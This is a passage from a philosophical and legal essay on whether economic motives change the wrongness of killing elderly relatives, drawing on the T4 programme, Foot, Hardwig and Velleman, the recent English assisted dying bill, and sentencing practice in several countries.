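Witch killings in Tanzania show something similar. *Same-sex competition and sexual conflict expressed through witchcraft accusations* notes that the supposed witches are mostly older women and are more likely to be murdered when incomes fall. The economist Edward Miguel had found this pattern by comparing murders with rainfall. The killers, typically relatives, accuse the woman of witchcraft instead of saying that they can't afford to feed her. This suggests that they know their neighbours would not accept poverty as a reason, which gives some support to Rachels.

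So Rachels explains famine customs well, but other customs only in part. Even where he is right, he explains why people followed a custom but doesn't show that it was permissible. If Arfeq's choice was justified, it was because he could not both feed his children and fetch Kigtaq. That justification doesn't apply to Daniel, because nobody in his house will starve if Ruth lives.

### Counting the cost of lives

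In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, the German professors Binding and Hoche (1920) argued that the state should permit some killings, partly because of the cost of care. They were writing in a wealthy industrial country that had lost nearly two million soldiers. They asked whether some lives had permanently lost all value, both for the person living them and for society. Karl Binding, a jurist, contrasted battlefields covered with dead young men with asylums that took great care of patients whose lives, he claimed, had negative value, and he complained that this care wasted labour, patience and wealth. Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist, put the average cost of keeping such a patient at 1,300 marks a year and the number of patients at 20,000 to 30,000, which comes to between 26 and 39 million marks a year.

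*The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*, from the German memorial site T4-Denkmal, traces an idea of this kind to Adolf Jost, a philosophy student who called in 1895 for a legal "right to die". Jost appealed to compassion and to how little benefit he thought sick people's lives offered. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argues in *The Nazi Doctors* that Jost was really defending the state's right to kill for the health of the nation.

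Binding and Hoche ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live, and required that the patient be incurable and either long for death or accept it. They would let relatives apply for permission, but worried about their motives: "Hatred can also assume the mask of compassion, and Cain killed his brother Abel."

These limits were much weaker than they looked. If a patient was unconscious, or had never been able to understand his condition, it was enough that he *would* have accepted death. Somebody else had to judge whether he would have, and that might well be the relatives who were tired of looking after him or the state that was paying for his care.

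Hoche himself had once taken a stricter view of what could justify a death. In *Medical explanation*, his half of the book, Hoche (1920) recalled a dying child with a rare brain disorder whom he could have examined after death if the child had died in hospital. He could have hastened the death by a few hours without anyone knowing. He did not, because he thought his wish for scientific knowledge was too weak a reason to shorten a life. If a few hours of a dying child's life outweighed a scientific discovery, it is hard to see how saving 1,300 marks a year could outweigh decades of someone else's life.

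Many Germans objected to the book, and Facing History's *Attitudes toward Life and Death* reports that most people in 1920 did not think society's needs should decide who lived. The Nazi government secretly adopted the book's idea. From 1939 its programme, later known as T4, killed about 70,000 patients in less than two years. It asked institutions to register patients, including those with senile illnesses, and to report what work they could do. After the war, investigators found a report in which a statistician calculated that killing 70,273 people had saved 885,439,800 Reichsmarks. He assumed that each patient would have cost 3.50 marks a day for ten years of 360 days. His calculation has the same form as Daniel's and leaves out the victims' lives.

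Philosophers disagree about what made these killings wrong, mostly because they disagree about what the killings imply for euthanasia. Foot, in *Euthanasia* (1977), emphasised whom the death was meant to benefit. She defined euthanasia as a death chosen for the good of the person who dies. The Nazis killed their patients to spare others trouble and expense, so by her definition calling the programme "euthanasia" was a lie. Others emphasise consent. The patients had not asked to die, and officials deceived their families about the cause of death.

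Karl Brandt's defence at Nuremberg helps to distinguish these explanations. Brandt, a doctor who had helped to run the programme, told the court that he had acted out of pity for the patients. If the killings were wrong because of a bad motive, sincere pity would have been a defence. Hardly anyone thinks it would be, because pity does not entitle a doctor to kill people who have not agreed to die.

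But a lack of consent can't be the whole explanation either. A doctor may set the broken leg of a patient who is unable to consent, because the treatment is for her benefit. The lack of consent is so serious in the T4 killings because the patients lost their lives while other people benefited. Put this way, Foot's point doesn't depend on what Brandt felt.

In T4, unlike in Gain, cost also helped to decide who died, since patients who could do useful work had a better chance of being spared. We can therefore condemn the use of cost as part of what the state did, and not only as the officials' motive. In a sermon in August 1941, the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, warned that if people could kill their unproductive fellow human beings, everyone would be in danger when they grew old and frail.

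## Does it change things if the old person agrees, or asks to die to save money?

The patients whom the Nazi doctors killed had not asked to die, and Ruth doesn't ask to die in Gain, Need or Mercy. In Request, she asks to die because her care would use up the money her grandchildren would otherwise inherit. Suppose she thinks about this for months before asking Daniel, who isn't in the will, for the sedative. The economic reason is now hers, not his, so we need to ask how her agreement affects the objection to killing her, and whether her reason for agreeing matters.

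### What consent can cancel

In *Euthanasia* (1977), Foot argued that permission can stop a killing from violating the person's right to life, much as Daniel doesn't steal Ruth's car if she gives it to him. The right to life is mainly a right to be left alone, and the person who holds it can release somebody from the duty to respect it. The permission is usually narrow. Ruth might let only Daniel kill her, on a particular day and with a particular drug.

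Some people object that the right to life is inalienable. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that waiving a right is different from giving it up for good. If you let a friend into your house, you still have the right to keep everybody else out, and you can ask the friend to leave. Similarly, Ruth can take back her permission until she drinks the tea.

Consent matters much less to those who think that life is sacred, or who agree with Finnis that nobody may choose to destroy a basic good. On their view, Ruth had no power to permit the killing. Kant also thought that people have duties to themselves. In the *Groundwork* he argued that a man who killed himself because a series of misfortunes had made him weary of life would be using himself merely as a means to a bearable existence. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he even counted selling a tooth for transplant as partly murdering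 oneself. He was less sure about people who die for the sake of others. He asked whether a man bitten by a mad dog did wrong by killing himself so that he wouldn't harm anybody when he went mad, but gave no answer. Ruth also acts for others, but she would only be saving her grandchildren from losing a legacy.

The accounts of why killing is wrong also disagree about whether Ruth's request to die matters. If killing is wrong because it goes against the victim's will, the objection no longer applies once she asks to die. If it is wrong because of what the victim loses, the objection remains, since Ruth loses the same five years whether she agrees or not. Foot accepted both ideas by treating them as different kinds of objection.

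### For whose sake?

The dictionary Foot consulted defined euthanasia as bringing about a quiet and easy death. She pointed out that a murderer who was careful to drug his victim could then call his act euthanasia, and this is what Daniel does in Gain. Her own definition avoids this by requiring that the death be for the good of the person who dies. It also requires that the person's life seem to be an evil to them and not a good.

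Gain does not meet this definition, for two reasons. Foot thought that life is normally a good to anyone who has a minimum of ordinary human goods, such as the support of a family or community, enough to eat, rest at night and some hope for the future. Someone can have more bad than good in her life and still benefit when a doctor saves it. Ruth is often in pain, but she has these goods, so her life is probably still a good to her. Daniel also kills her for the estate, so Gain would not be euthanasia even if pain had destroyed all these goods.

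So the killer's reason helps to decide whether a killing is euthanasia, but it doesn't follow that it helps to decide whether the killing is wrong. Foot judged wrongness by two virtues, justice and charity. Justice concerns what people owe one another, including leaving one another alone, and charity is concern for other people's good. She imagined a retreating army that has to abandon a wounded soldier to starvation or a cruel enemy. Shooting him might be kinder, but if he demands to be left alive, his comrades have no right to do it. Justice forbids the shooting even though charity favours it. Killing Ruth out of mercy is wrong for the same reason, however sincere Daniel's pity is, because she has not agreed to die.

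In Request, by contrast, Ruth has waived her right, so Daniel does her no injustice, but killing her is still contrary to charity because her life is a good to her. Foot discussed this kind of case, in which people want to die to spare their families. She thought we might refuse to let them give up their lives for us, and that killing them could not then be for their own sake. Her definition therefore excludes Request as well as Gain, although the two cases are very different.

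Doing what Ruth wants doesn't show that Daniel is acting for her sake, since people who lend money to a gambler also do what he wants. If Daniel cares about his mother's good, he should look for other ways to give her what she wants. She could give the grandchildren some of the money now, or move somewhere cheaper. He could also ask the grandchildren whether they want a legacy on these terms, and most grandchildren would be horrified.

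He is also free to refuse, because being permitted to do something doesn't oblige him to do it. *Voluntary Active Euthanasia* (Brock 1992) defends the practice by appealing to two values, patients' self-determination and their well-being. In the cases that persuade most people, a dying patient in agony asks for help to die, and both values favour giving it. In Ruth's case the two values conflict, because she has chosen to die but dying isn't good for her.

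### Hardwig's duty to die

Ruth thinks of her death as a gift, but the American philosopher John Hardwig thinks that such a death can be an obligation. His paper *Is There a Duty to Die?* (1997) begins with the outrage that followed when Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado, said that old people had a duty to die. Hardwig thought that modern medicine and an individualistic culture had led people to believe they had a right to live no matter how much this burdened their families.

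Hardwig's main example is an 87-year-old woman with congestive heart failure, who had less than an even chance of living another six months. She was lucid, terrified of dying, and insisted on the most aggressive treatment, which kept her alive for almost two years. Her only close relative, a 55-year-old daughter, looked after her and lost her own savings, home and career. Hardwig thinks that losing everything you own and your career at 55 is clearly a greater burden than losing a 50 percent chance of six more months at 87. If he is right, the person who dies doesn't always make the greatest sacrifice.

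He gives no formula for when the duty arises, but he lists what makes it more likely. The most important condition is that your continued life would impose heavy burdens on the people who love you, whether in care, money or ruined plans. The duty grows as you get older, because you have less to give up. It is also stronger if you have had a full life, if your relatives' lives have been hard, if they have already made sacrifices for you, or if you spent lavishly when you could have saved for old age. It is weaker if you adapt well to your illness or still have a lot to offer your family. He wants families to discuss this openly, since a person who decides alone may misjudge what the others can bear.

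Ruth has no such duty in Request. She is old, but she pays for her own care, and her grandchildren lose only inheritance money. If a smaller inheritance counted as a heavy burden, every old person with savings and heirs would impose one by staying alive. In Need, Ruth is closer to Hardwig's patient, because her care will eventually leave Daniel destitute.

Critics have replied that the daughter lost her home because her country left her to bear the cost of her mother's illness, and that decent public long-term care would have protected both women. Hardwig can answer that this doesn't help a daughter who has to pay this month. Arfeq had to choose between his children and Kigtaq, even if a better-organised society would have spared him the choice.

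Hardwig has more trouble with the objection that the duty would fall mostly on the poor. Suppose two women of 84 have the same illness, the same care bills of $60,000 a year and five years to live. One has $300,000 and can pay for all five years. The other has $60,000, so after a year her daughter has to give up her job. On Hardwig's view, the second woman may well have a duty to die and the first does not, although they differ only in their savings. He also thinks the duty is stronger when the relatives have had hard lives, and such relatives are more often poor. The poor often do have heavier obligations in an unjust society, and we could accept that this is one of them. But we should then say that society is taking something from the second woman, as well as that she owes something to her daughter.

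A person can also owe her family something without owing them her death. Hardwig's patient might have had a duty to accept less aggressive treatment, or to let strangers look after her, and her daughter was entitled to say that she couldn't spend the last of her own savings. Foot counted support in old age among the things children owe their parents, though she thought it depended partly on social arrangements. So an old woman who accepts reasonable help is accepting what she is owed.

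*To Die or Not to Die*, a letter to the journal that published Hardwig's essay, criticizes him for beginning with a personal story and then steering into the "hazardous zone" of health and social policy. That worry is reasonable, because a duty that a thoughtful man accepts for himself becomes pressure when a hospital or an heir mentions it to a patient. Even if some old people have a duty to die, nobody else may carry it out for them. The patient in Hardwig's essay wanted to live, and killing her would have been unjust however much it saved her daughter.

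### The harm of having the option

The American philosopher David Velleman thought that merely having the option to die could harm people, even if nobody pressed them and they chose wisely. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), he compared this option to a dinner invitation. Someone who is invited can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent by default and has to give a reason for declining.

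Most people are alive by default, and nobody asks them to explain why. Once an old woman has a recognised option to die, her relatives may see her survival, and everything it costs them, as her choice. She may feel she has to justify staying alive, which is hard to do. If they don't find her reasons good enough, she may lose their respect and some of the pleasure she took in their company, which was part of what made her life worth living.

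Suppose we could put numbers on how good each outcome would be for Ruth:

| Outcome | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| She lives five more years and nobody questions it | 10 |
| She dies now | 4 |
| She lives five more years and feels that she has to justify it | 3 |

Without the option, she gets 10. With it, that outcome is no longer available, so her best choice is to die, which gives her 4. The option leaves her 6 worse off, even though she has made no mistake and nobody has forced her. The usual safeguards wouldn't detect this, because they check whether the patient is competent, informed and free from coercion.

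Velleman opposed a formal right to euthanasia, though he did not think euthanasia was always wrong. One difficulty for him is that patients in many countries already have the right to refuse life-saving treatment. A man on dialysis stays alive by choice, and his family knows it, but hardly anybody wants to abolish his right to stop. Velleman can reply that far fewer people are in this position than would be if every dependent old person could ask to die. His argument also leaves out the people in unbearable pain who lose a great deal by not having the option. To weigh their loss against Ruth's, we would need to know how many people there are of each kind.

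Velleman's point bears on how Daniel should answer his mother. If he says he will think about it, she learns that her death is something the family can discuss. If he refuses at once, she may again be able to go on living without having to justify it.

### A relative who stands to gain

Ruth's economic motive concerns the same $300,000 as Daniel's in Gain, but it is very different because she wants to give the money away, while he wants to take it from her. Bentham would have classed Daniel's motive as pecuniary interest and Ruth's as goodwill.

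Suppose Ruth asks to die for the sake of her family, but her will leaves everything to Daniel and he is delighted. If she really has waived her right, his greed doesn't restore it, just as it doesn't make his phone call in Refused Treatment wrong. But he gains $5,000 for every month sooner she dies, and this motive gives us much more reason to doubt that she asked freely.

Consent cancels an objection only if the person is competent, knows the relevant facts and decides without improper pressure. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) helps explain the last condition. On his account, roughly, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to violate her rights and she has no reasonable alternative but to give in. Suppose Daniel does one of the following before Ruth asks to die.

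| What Daniel does | Does her consent stand? |
|---|---|
| Tells her that her savings have run out, which is false | No, because she is deciding on a false belief |
| Threatens to dismiss her nurses unless she asks | No, because he has no right to carry out the threat |
| Tells her truthfully that he can't go on looking after her, and offers to find someone who can | Yes, if there really is someone |
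| Reminds her every week what her care costs and how little will be left | Doubtful |
| Shows her the accounts once, because she asks to see them | Yes |

Wertheimer's account doesn't settle whether the weekly reminders coerce Ruth, since everything Daniel says is true and he threatens nothing. But Ruth depends on him for company and meals, and she can't walk away from the conversation. A remark that a healthy person would shrug off may be more than she can resist the fiftieth time she hears it. In many places, a court will set aside a will that someone obtained by wearing down a dependent person. It would be odd to require less freedom for Ruth's decision to die than for her will.

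This kind of pressure is a real possibility. A House of Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* includes evidence from the chief executive of Hourglass, a British charity that works against the abuse of older people and is neutral on assisted dying. The chief executive told members of Parliament that there was an "epidemic" of such abuse, and that some of it came from "people just wanting to have their inheritance now" and some from older people's feeling that they were a burden.

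If Daniel pressured Ruth severely enough to invalidate her consent, Request is morally equivalent to Gain. If a granddaughter applied the pressure and Daniel had no way of knowing, he still kills a woman who hasn't validly agreed, but we would blame him much less. In Broad's terms, his act would be formally right and materially wrong, at least for someone who thinks a free request would have justified the killing.

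### How often do people name money or being a burden?

Oregon has let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults since 1997. They wrote 637 prescriptions in 2025, up from 609 the year before, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026). *Assisted Suicide* (2026), by CARE, a Christian group that campaigns against the practice, cites state figures that about two in five of those who died were worried about being a burden on family, friends and caregivers, while 89 percent mentioned being less able to do things that made life enjoyable.

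Far fewer people mention money. Tom Jeanne, Oregon's deputy state health officer, told Irish legislators in 2023 that only 5 percent of participants were concerned about the financial implications of treatment. Jeanne (2023) added that most had some college education and that everyone whose insurance status the state knew was insured.

Canada allows assisted dying for people with a grievous and irremediable medical condition, including some who aren't close to death. The latest figures, for 2024, are in Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). As ARPA Canada, another Christian campaign group, quotes them, 48.4 percent of the people near a natural death and 50.3 percent of the others felt they were a burden on family, friends or caregivers. Fewer than five people gave this as their only source of suffering, and those who mentioned it typically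 named nearly seven sources.

Campaigners on both sides use these numbers, but they are weaker evidence than either side would like. A patient may feel like a burden for reasons unrelated to money, such as hating that his wife has to wash him. Oregon's financial question is about the cost of treatment, so a woman like Ruth, who can pay her bills but wants to leave an inheritance, might not be counted under it. Patients under pressure from an heir have reasons not to mention it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, points out that Oregon destroys its source records after each annual report, so nobody can check the figures later.

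Above all, the figures don't show how many people would have made a different decision without the worry. Broad's test of removing one motive at a time could answer this, and a few Canadian cases have come close to it by accident. Baroness Finlay, a palliative care doctor, told the House of Lords about a review by the Ontario coroner that described people who had asked for an assisted death because of money troubles and been approved, then dropped the request when donors came forward. Lack of money was the decisive reason for those patients, but these cases don't show how many others were like them.

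### The bill for England and Wales

British legislators recently had to decide whether such reasons should matter in law. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives. Ruth, with five years left, would not have qualified. But six months of residential care can cost £25,000 to £40,000, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (6th Day)* (2026), so a dying person could have saved her heirs a large sum by asking for that help.

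In June 2025 the House of Commons voted on a clause that would have excluded from assisted dying anybody "substantially motivated by" certain considerations. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025) lists these as including not wanting to be a burden, financial considerations and a lack of adequate housing. The clause did not become part of the bill, which passed the Commons by 23 votes. Opponents proposed the same list in the House of Lords. Baroness Coffey wanted instead to require that the person be "acting for their own sake rather than for the benefit of others". This is close to Foot's definition of euthanasia, but it concerns the patient's motive rather than the helper's.

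Lord Falconer, who was in charge of the bill in the Lords, opposed all these tests. In the debate of 16 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026), he said people should have the choice whatever their reasons, and that money might well be one of them. Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked whether Falconer was really content for poor people to end their lives because they were poor, and argued that a decision forced on somebody by lack of money was not a free choice. Falconer replied that he was strongly against denying poor people a choice that others had. He also distinguished pressure from another person, which everyone wanted to forbid, from the influence of a person's circumstances.

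Falconer's distinction is right about consent. A man who takes a dangerous job because he is poor does consent to it, and banning him from the job would leave him just as poor. But a person can validly consent to something that other people should never have let her need. Finlay's Canadian cases suggest that if somebody asks to die because she lacks money, we owe her an offer of the money before anybody offers her a lethal drug.

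The government was neutral on the bill, but the health minister, Baroness Merron, warned that a ban on certain motives would be hard to apply. According to Parallel Parliament, she said a person might have several motives and it was unclear who could separate them. Baroness Fox suggested that doctors should ask patients why they wanted to die, since a woman who said she was a burden might find out from her family that she wasn't. Falconer liked this idea. He gave the deliberately absurd example of a patient who wants to die because of a noise in his head that is really coming from a building site due to close tomorrow. He later put forward amendments that would have required doctors to ask. Asking seems the right way to use a patient's motive, because the answer can reveal coercion or a problem that can be solved, and nobody has to judge whether a patient's reasons for dying are good enough.

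None of these proposals became law. The bill ran out of time in the Lords on 24 April 2026, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Assisted dying bill runs out of time in House of Lords*. Lauren Edwards, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced an almost identical bill in June, and the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September. According to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026), opponents argued that the bill might expose vulnerable people to coercion and had too few safeguards for disabled people. Edwards predicted that assisted dying would eventually become legal, and Alexandra Mullock, a professor of health law at the University of Manchester, writes in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt* (2026) that the debate is far from over. Helping another person to commit suicide is still a crime in England and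 Wales, whatever that person's reason for wanting to die.

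## How do courts treat motive when someone has killed an elderly relative?

In England and Wales, a killer's motive makes almost no difference to whether he is guilty of murder. A son who poisons his mother out of pity commits the same crime as one who does it to get her house. But motive can change his sentence by many years, and in some other countries it can determine which crime he has committed, or whether he has committed one at all.

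### Three doctors

In English law, murder is unlawfully killing someone with the intention to kill or to cause really serious harm. Many countries whose law derives from English law have similar definitions. Motive is not part of the definition. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, but they often present one as evidence, since a son's gambling debts, for example, make it less likely that his mother's overdose was an accident.

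Herring (2020), in *Criminal Law*, illustrates the rule with three versions of one case. A doctor gives Bill, a terminally ill patient, a large dose of painkillers, and he dies within 24 hours. In the first version, she wants to ease his pain and knows that the drug will hasten his death. In the second, she wants to end his suffering by killing him. In the third, she wants him dead because he has left her a large sum in his will.

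The doctor who wants the legacy clearly intends Bill's death, so a jury can convict her of murder. The doctor who thinks Bill has suffered enough also intends his death, because it is her means of ending his pain. Herring expects her to argue that her main aim was to relieve pain. This is not a legal defence, but the jurors may ignore the judge's directions and acquit her. The first doctor corresponds to Daniel in Gain, and the second to Daniel in Mercy.

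The doctor who only wants to ease the pain is harder to classify. In Woollin (1998), the House of Lords ruled that jurors may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from what he did and he realised this. This is close to Sidgwick's wide sense of intention, and it would allow jurors to convict the doctor. Herring thinks they presumably wouldn't, and notes that some cases suggest a special defence for doctors who give lethal pain relief without aiming at death. So for doctors the English courts come close to the doctrine of double effect, but Daniel is not a doctor and could not count on this defence in Pain Relief.

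In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction of Frances Inglis, a loving mother who had given her severely brain-damaged son a fatal injection of heroin because she believed he was suffering. The Lord Chief Justice explained that the law of murder does not distinguish between people who kill from malevolence and people who kill from love. The Law Commission, the official body that advises the government on law reform, states in *Homicide law* (2025) that someone who kills a person at that person's request would ordinarily be guilty of murder too.

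A few killers are guilty only of manslaughter because they have a partial defence, such as diminished responsibility (a medical condition impaired their judgement) or having survived a suicide pact. Neither defence requires a good motive.

Motive can matter before the trial, because prosecutors may decide that a trial is not in the public interest. The Justice Gap's *CPS revisits mercy killing guidance to 'fill the void'* reported that in 2022 the Crown Prosecution Service consulted on guidance that would give weight to the fact that a relative had acted "wholly out of compassion". The Law Commission notes that the final guidance, published in 2023, draws heavily on the policy for assisted suicide. Under that policy, prosecutors accept that a relative may well benefit from the death, and consider whether the benefit was their motive.

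### Thirty years or fifteen

Every murderer in England and Wales receives a life sentence, but the judge sets a minimum term that he must serve before he can be considered for release. Schedule 21 to the *Sentencing Act 2020* gives the starting points for that term. For an adult, the ordinary starting point is 15 years. It rises to 30 years if the seriousness of the offence is "particularly high", which normally includes murder for gain, such as killing during a robbery or burglary, for payment, or "in the expectation of gain as a result of the death". Daniel fits the last description in Gain.

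In Mercy, the killer's minimum term would start at 15 years, and the judge could reduce it because the killer believed he was acting mercifully. The judge could also increase it, since planning, abuse of trust and the victim's vulnerability through age are aggravating factors. The same factors apply in Gain, unless the judge has already allowed for them in choosing the starting point. Inglis's trial judge set a minimum term of nine years, and the Court of Appeal cut it to five.

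The schedule has no category for killing out of need. In Need, Daniel aims to avoid destitution, but he expects to get the estate, so the schedule read literally would give a starting point of 30 years. A judge who thought this too harsh could start at 15, since the schedule lists only what would "normally" count as particularly serious. From either starting point, the judge could arrive at a minimum term of any length.

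The fifteen extra years for the same dose seem to reflect a judgement about motive, but they don't have to mean that Gain is more wrong than Mercy. The Law Commission defines seriousness as a combination of the harm, the offender's culpability and wider social factors. The harm to Ruth is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the other two. Parliament may have thought that greedy killers deserve more blame, or that they are easier to deter, since an heir who calculates his gain may also consider the punishment he risks.

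### Greed in German law, selfishness in Swiss law

Until 1941, German law defined murder as killing with premeditation. The Nazi government replaced this with a list of criteria, borrowing from Swiss drafts, and the list is still in section 211 of the German Criminal Code. A murderer is someone who kills for pleasure, for sexual gratification, from greed or from other base motives, who kills treacherously, cruelly or by means that endanger the public, or who kills to commit or conceal another crime. Any one of these is enough, and the penalty is life imprisonment. Intentional killing that meets none of the criteria is manslaughter, which normally carries at least five years in prison.

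In Gain, greed makes Daniel a murderer under German law. German courts have also treated killing to escape maintenance payments as greed, so greed can include wanting to avoid an expense. But they understand greed as a ruthless pursuit of gain by any means, which hardly describes a man who fears destitution.

Daniel might still be a murderer in Need and Mercy, because poisoning the tea of someone who suspects nothing is treacherous. German courts long made an exception for people who killed for what they took to be the victim's good. In 2019 the Federal Court of Justice narrowed this exception, so pity alone is no longer enough. The killing must follow the victim's express wish or, if she can no longer decide for herself, a wish that there are objectively understandable reasons to presume she has. German legislators gave motive a larger place in the definition of murder than English judges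 did, but in applying this exception German judges have shifted their focus from the killer's feelings to the victim's will.

Swiss law gives motive more weight than German law does when someone helps another person to commit suicide. Under article 115 of the Swiss Criminal Code, helping is a crime only if the helper acts from selfish motives, and the penalty is up to five years in prison. The standard examples are wanting to inherit and wanting to stop supporting the person. Organisations such as Dignitas can operate in Switzerland because of this rule.

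In Request, much depends on who performs the last act. Daniel kills Ruth if he injects the drug, but if she drinks it herself, knowing what it is, she kills herself with his help.

| | England and Wales | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Murder: life, with a starting point of 30 years | Murder: life | Probably murder: ten years to life |
| Mercy | Murder: life, with a starting point of 15 years | Murder if treacherous, otherwise manslaughter | Intentional homicide: normally at least five years |
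| Request, and Ruth drinks it herself | Assisting suicide: up to 14 years | Generally no homicide offence | No crime unless Daniel's motive is selfish |
| Request, and Daniel injects it | Murder: life | Killing on request: six months to five years | Killing on request: up to three years if his motive is honourable |

Daniel is not in Ruth's will in Request, so in Switzerland he could hand her the cup without committing a crime. If he were her heir and did it in order to inherit, he could go to prison. This seems to support Slote's view that a bad motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. But legislators may have used the selfish motive only as a sign that the person was in danger from the heir, who has a reason to talk his mother into dying if he wants the money.

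### When the money runs out

Yasuharu Katagiri, of Kyoto, was 54 when he killed his 86-year-old mother in February 2006. A Japanese school handout on social security, *社会保障について２* (2025), describes what led to the killing. His mother developed dementia after his father died in 1995. By 2005 she was getting up every fifteen minutes at night and wandering off while he was at work. He took leave, then quit his job that September and couldn't find work he could do at home.

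His unemployment benefit stopped in December. He went to the welfare office three times, but officials refused his request for temporary public assistance because he was still able to work. He had borrowed to the limit on his card, and he ate once every two days so that his mother could eat. His father had taught him to go without rather than borrow, and never to be a burden to others.

On 31 January he owed 30,000 yen in rent, which a relative had already cut to half the normal amount, and he had about 7,000 yen left. He cleaned the flat, wrote to his relatives and the landlord, and took his mother out in her wheelchair to see the busy city centre. That night he wept and told her they had no money and could not go on living. She stroked his head, told him not to cry and said they would be together. According to the handout, she then said she would do it if he couldn't. He strangled her and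 tried to kill himself.

The Kyoto District Court found that Katagiri's mother had consented to being killed. It gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years in prison, The Japan Times reported. Prosecutors had asked for three years, though they too expressed sympathy. Judge Ryuichi Higashio spoke of the hopelessness of caring for her day and night, and added, "We cannot say the defendant lacked understanding for the preciousness of life." Many Japanese accounts of the trial also report that he said the care and welfare systems were themselves in question. He told Katagiri to go on living, for his mother's sake as well.

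The son in a recent South Korean case also planned to die with his mother. The Korea Times' *Caregiver tragedy* reports that he had looked after her in Goyang, near Seoul, for eleven years after she had a brain haemorrhage. She later developed Alzheimer's disease, broke her hip and lost the use of her legs. His brother had paid most of the household's costs until losing his job, and his sister then stopped sending money too. The landlord wanted the flat back, and the siblings suggested a nursing home, but the mother had often said, "Kill me rather than send me to a nursing home."

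On 4 March 2025 the son, who was in his forties, gave her a sleeping pill, and she died of strangulation at the age of 82. He and his 86-year-old father then tried to kill themselves. The car's dashboard camera recorded them talking about the killing, and the recording became the main evidence that the father had joined in the plan.

The trial court sentenced the son to seven years and the father to three. It said that they had looked after her carefully for more than ten years at great sacrifice, and that her refusal to enter a home had contributed to their extreme frustration. The defence argued that her words amounted to a request or consent. The appeal judges disagreed, because the men had talked in the car about having killed her against her will and had apologised for it. The judges also said that murder does irreparable damage and that severe punishment was inevitable. South Korea's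 Supreme Court upheld both sentences on 20 May 2026.

A month earlier, a court in Gwangju had sentenced a 63-year-old farmer named Park to six years for strangling his mother at the family's burial plot. Asia Economy's *Son in His 60s Sentenced to 6 Years in Prison* reports that he had supported her for about 25 years and had looked after her alone for the four years since her dementia diagnosis. Towards the end, she insisted on living in the back of a truck, and he reported her missing more than 70 times in each of two months. The court called killing a parent "an anti-human and anti-social crime", but took into account his lifelong support, his financial and psychological distress, the impulsiveness of the crime, and his siblings' plea for leniency.

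### Consent, blame and motive

All three sons had cared for their mothers for years and were short of money, but only Katagiri avoided prison. Consent explains part of the difference. In Japan, killing someone who consents is a separate crime that carries six months to seven years, whereas murder normally carries at least five years. South Korea has a similar lesser crime, but the Goyang judges' finding ruled it out. The judges also had to apply a stricter rule for killing a parent, which normally carries at least seven years instead of five. Lim (2026) reports in *Killing a parent* that hundreds of such cases in recent years have led people to question this rule.

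Katagiri's mother may not have given valid consent by philosophers' standards. She had severe dementia and depended completely on her son, who had just told her that they could not go on living. The Goyang mother's words were more explicit, but someone who says she would rather die than enter a home is refusing the home, not asking to die. The Korean judges were probably right about her, and the Japanese judge may have been generous to Katagiri.

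Japanese judges who think a killer deserves little blame can be similarly lenient without finding that the victim consented. In a case from Ehime published by the Courts of Japan (2007), the defendant strangled an 89-year-old mother with a cord. The court convicted the defendant of ordinary murder, but reduced the sentence to three years because of the circumstances and suspended it for five.

Courts can still condemn a killing that the victim requested. Another Japanese judgment concerns a woman who killed her husband in 2010 because he asked her to. She had cared for him almost alone since he injured his spinal cord about 36 years earlier. The court called her method cold and merciless, and said that his physical suffering could not be overlooked. It also considered her decades of devoted care, and suspended her two-and-a-half-year sentence.

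The judges in these cases said that the death was a grave and irreparable harm, but gave lighter sentences because of the killers' exhaustion, hardship, remorse and years of devoted care. Most of these are not motives. Devoted care is evidence of good character, and exhaustion makes it harder to choose well, but neither is what a person wants to achieve by killing.

Economic despair did not guarantee a light sentence. The Japan Times reported that in 2015 a court in Mie suspended the sentence of Shinya Fujii, a homeless man in debt who had strangled his 60-year-old father in the small car where they lived. Fujii said his father had urged him to do it. But Kim's *Supreme Court Confirms 17-Year Sentence for Man Who Killed Son and Mother* reports that a man in South Korea received 17 years for killing two relatives out of economic despair. One of the victims was his 12-year-old son, who was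 not elderly and could not have agreed to die.

Japanese courts have been much harsher when they found no devotion. The Japan Times (2023) reported an 11-year sentence for Junko Yamamoto, 78, who had killed her mentally ill husband with the help of their son and another man. The judge said that she had shunned him for years. Her motive was surely worse than Katagiri's, but her case also differs in that three people planned the killing and she denied taking part. In a third judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the court gave a life sentence to a man who had gambled away his family's living expenses and killed an 80-year-old stranger while robbing them of about 90,000 yen. He also lacked money, but his crime included a robbery, so we can't attribute the whole difference in sentencing to greed.

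How the killer caused the death may matter more than the motive. *Woman left elderly father to starve to death* (Yoon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a court in Incheon sentenced a woman to three and a half years for abandoning her ailing father, not for intentionally killing him. She had lived on his pension while he died of malnutrition. Her sentence was half that of the Goyang son, although few people would think better of her than of him. A pension normally stops when the pensioner dies, so she had a financial reason to keep him alive.

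English courts would have treated these cases differently again. Katagiri might have been able to use the suicide pact defence, if a jury believed his mother had truly agreed that they should both die. The Goyang son could not, because his mother was not part of the plan. Without another partial defence, he would receive a life sentence, however many years he had spent looking after her.

### What the killer may keep

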